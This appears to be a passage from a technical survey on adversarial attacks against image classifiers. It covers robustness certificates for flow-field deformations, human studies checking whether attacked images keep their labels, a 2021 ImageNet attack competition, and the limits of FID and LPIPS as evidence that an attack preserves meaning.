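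| Training | Random distortions | Optimised distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Mixup | 59.9% | 4.8% |
| l_2 attacks | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| l_infinity attacks (8/255) | 40.6% | 10.0% |

The adversarially trained networks have the lowest accuracy under random distortions and the highest under optimised ones, so an average-case test can't replace a worst-case one. Their low figures in the first column are mostly due to lower accuracy on unaltered images. The l_2-trained network had 56.1% accuracy on those images and kept 77% of it under random distortions, while the ordinary network started at 76.1% and kept 73%.

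### Certificates for flow fields

A certificate also covers altered images that no search would find, so the share of images that a network classifies correctly with a certificate is a lower bound on its robust accuracy. If certificates cover 60% of the images and the strongest known attack leaves 75% correctly classified, the robust accuracy is between 60% and 75%.

Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, produced the first certificates for general flow fields. They limit the length of each displacement to δ, and the difference between neighbouring pixels' displacements in each direction to γ. For every pixel, they compute the lowest and highest value it could take from any allowed reading point. They then carry these ranges through the network and certify the image if the correct class always gets the highest score.

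The smoothness limit matters because separate ranges for each pixel don't capture how the pixels move together. In one small example, two neighbouring pixels have values a = 0 and b = 0.5, and each may take its new value from up to half a pixel away in each direction. Then a can range from 0 to 0.25 and b from 0.25 to 0.75. The correct class leads by at least b − a − 0.125. With the lowest b and the highest a, this bound is −0.125, so the proof fails.

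But for a to rise to 0.25 and b to fall to 0.25, a's reading point must move half a pixel to the right and b's half a pixel to the left. If γ is 0.25, the two displacements can't differ that much. Ruoss and colleagues use this to show that the lead is at least 0.0625, which is enough for a certificate.

This perturbation set is closely related to Elastic's. In the early version of Elastic, with a limit of ε pixels and a kernel of width 3, neighbouring displacements differ by at most about 0.27ε in each direction. A certificate for δ = ε (measured in each direction separately) and γ = 0.27ε would therefore cover every Elastic image, except those whose warps sample from outside the picture, which Ruoss and colleagues exclude. However, they tested their method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are far smaller than the photographs Kang and colleagues designed Elastic for. Their method also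 can't certify large displacements. Even a small rotation moves pixels near the edge of an image a long way, so they recommend specialised methods for rotations.

*DeformRS* (2021) uses randomised smoothing, the voting method that Wong and Kolter applied to latent codes, but adds the random noise to the flow field. The certificate applies to the outcome of the vote, not to the underlying network, and holds with high probability rather than certainty. At a radius of 2 pixels, certified accuracy was 90% on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10.

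These figures sound much stronger than they are, because the radius limits the l_2 length of the whole flow field. Shifting a 28 by 28 digit by two pixels moves each of 784 pixels by 2, which gives the field a length of 2 · √784 = 56. A radius of 2 allows a uniform shift of only 0.07 pixels on MNIST and 0.06 on CIFAR-10. *DeformRS* acknowledges that certificates for such general fields cover only imperceptible deformations. Ruoss and colleagues bound each displacement separately, so the shift they allow doesn't shrink as the number of pixels grows.

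### Counting only images that keep their label

Neither a stronger search nor a certificate shows whether the original label is still correct for the altered image. The usual success rate counts an attack as successful even if it changed the true label. A fairer measure counts only attacks where the network is wrong and people still give the image its original label.

Checking whether people still see the original class can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose one attack fools a network on 95% of images, and people still see the original class in 80% of those. Its label-checked success rate is 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%. A second attack fools the network on only 80% of images, but people still see the original class in 98% of those, so its rate is 0.80 × 0.98 = 78.4%.

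The multiplication is valid only if the images people label are the ones that fooled the network. If the 80% refers to all attacked images, the first attack's rate could be anywhere from 75% to 80%, depending on how many of the images with changed labels also fooled the network. Changed labels are probably more common among the images that fooled it, since turning a cat into a dog is an easy way to get the answer "dog".

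Pixel attacks need this check too. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about a tenth of CIFAR-10 images lose their label when attacked. To make this estimate, three members of their research group labeled the 2,629 images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network, along with the unaltered versions. The test set has 10,000 images, so a tenth would be about 1,000, or more than a third of the network's apparent errors. This share is likely to grow as networks become more robust, because the valid attacks disappear first.

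The human study that tested Elastic for the 2023 benchmark also covered the other seven main attacks. For six of them, people gave the correct label for 90.0% to 93.4% of images, a little below the 95.4% for unaltered ones. For the seventh, Glitch, which splits the picture into bars and shifts their colours, people labelled only 80.2% of images correctly and judged 16.0% too corrupted or ambiguous. Kaufmann and colleagues give an average of 91.2% over the eight attacks, although the separate figures average 90.8%. By either average, people did far better than DINOv2, whose UA2 of 27.7 was the highest among the main results.

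The study's multiple-choice format may miss some label changes. If an attack makes a cat look like a lynx and "lynx" isn't among the options, people will probably still choose "cat".

Workers also checked labels in *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), which attacks networks with images from StyleGAN. Three people labelled each of 4,800 images of scenes and objects, and 99.2% of the majority votes matched the intended label. The match rate was 99.7% when the attack changed only the generator's noise inputs, which control fine detail, and 98.7% when it changed the style inputs, which have coarser effects. But when Song and colleagues used a GAN to attack certified classifiers, workers confirmed the intended label for fewer than 90% of the digits. How often an attack in a learned latent space preserves the label thus depends on the generator, the task and the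 size of the change.

### A competition with human judges

A 2021 competition on ImageNet built a label check into its scoring. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, describe two stages with automatic scoring and a final one with human judges, each using 5,000 photographs. The automatic score was

100 × success rate × √(1 − FID/200) × √(1 − 2(LPIPS − 0.2))

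The formula treats LPIPS distances below 0.2 as 0.2 and those above 0.7 as 0.7, and caps FID at 200. With a success rate of 80%, an FID of 50 and an LPIPS distance of 0.3, an entry would score about 62. The organisers included LPIPS so that teams had to alter the test images and couldn't just submit natural-looking photographs from public collections that networks already misclassify.

In the final stage, five people compared each successful image with its original. If a majority thought the content had changed, the image scored zero. Otherwise, its score was its average quality rating (on a scale up to 5) divided by 5, so an average rating of 3 added 0.6 to the total.

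The winning team scored 2,210 out of a possible 5,000, and a team called GoodAdv came second with 2,114. Among the final top five, GoodAdv had the lowest success rates in both automatic stages. The organisers attribute its second place to good image quality, but the reason seems to be that its attack had become much more successful. The winners report an average quality of 2.85 for their own images and 2.3 for GoodAdv's. Dividing the final scores by these values implies success rates in the final stage of about 78% for the winners and 92% for GoodAdv.

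Although the competition's rules allowed any kind of change to an image, the winning attack limited how much each pixel could change. For each image, it tried l_infinity budgets from 4 to 64 levels and kept the smallest one that fooled a separate group of networks. *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), which describes the method, reports that it placed first among 1,559 teams. Under these rules, adjusting a pixel budget to each image scored better than attacking outside pixel space.

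### Newer audits

*SCOOTER*, the largest recent human study, collected ratings from 346 people on six attacks that have no pixel budget. Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked ones from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack counts as imperceptible only if a statistical test confirms that its average rating is within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs. This is stricter than finding no significant difference, which could happen because the study had too few raters.

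The attacks targeted an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and used 2,966 photographs. The number of attacked images in the table was calculated from the success rates. The Fréchet distance is similar to FID but uses DINOv2 features, and lower values are supposed to mean more realistic images.

| Attack | Success rate | Rating, attacked | Rating, real | Attacked images | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
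| Hue and saturation shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 421 | 1,329 |
| cAdv (colours) | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 914 | 548 |
| NCF (colours) | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2,735 | 147 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 1,341 | 696 |
| AdvPP (diffusion) | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 241 | 1,865 |
| ACA (diffusion) | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1,270 | 793 |

No attack came close to passing. AdvPP had the smallest gap, 1.1 points, but rarely fooled the network. NCF fooled it most often and was the easiest to detect. Within each attack, whether an image also fooled other networks correlated only weakly with how easy it was to detect (−0.16 to 0.08).

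DiffAttack did much worse here than in the study by Shaar and colleagues, where people took 57% of its images for unmodified originals. That study computed the images on an ordinary network. The attack may need to make larger changes to fool a robust one, which would fit Kang and colleagues' warning about inspecting images made against weak defences.

*SCOOTER* also tested whether GPT-4o could replace human raters, at about $5 per attack instead of £215. GPT-4o rated 95% of NCF's images negatively but only 29% of AdvPP's, so it missed most of the changes that people also found hardest to see.

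The formal definition in *SCOOTER* requires an adversarial image to keep its label, but the raters judged only whether the image looked modified. Like the 2018 stAdv study, *SCOOTER* therefore doesn't test whether people still give the image its original label. The June 2026 survey by Alotaibi and Ahmed also compares attacks without this check, using success rate, transferability, number of queries, perplexity (a measure of how natural a text is) and ability to evade defences.

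### Why FID and LPIPS are not enough

Researchers often use FID and LPIPS to support the claim that an attack preserves meaning, because both are free and instant. Neither measures it.

FID compares whole sets of images, so it doesn't account for which altered image came from which original. An attack that swapped every cat photograph in a test set with a dog photograph could have an FID of exactly zero, even though the correct label for every image had changed. FID can detect unnatural images, but it can miss label changes that leave images looking natural.

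In *SCOOTER*, ranking the attacks by Fréchet distance almost reversed the order that people gave, with NCF best and AdvPP worst. But the estimated distance tends to be too high when a set contains few images, and the distances in the table mostly fall as the number of images rises. AdvPP had only 241 images and NCF had 2,735, so the ranking by distance may largely reflect how often each attack succeeded. A fair comparison would use the same number of images for each attack.

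LPIPS compares each image with its own original, so it would detect the swapped cats and dogs. But it measures how much the features change overall, not whether the change affects the label. Closing the small gap in a handwritten 5 turns it into a 6 but alters only a few features. Repainting a red car blue alters many, though the image still shows a car. If the car's LPIPS distance is larger, no threshold can accept the car and reject the digit. And if an attack uses LPIPS as its limit, a low distance is no longer independent evidence.

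LPIPS is a poor substitute for human judgment, even for deciding whether an image looks modified. *SCOOTER* compared human ratings of individual images with 15 metrics, including LPIPS. For each attack, the best metric's correlation with the ratings was between 0.10 and 0.46, and no metric matched the ratings reliably across all six attacks.
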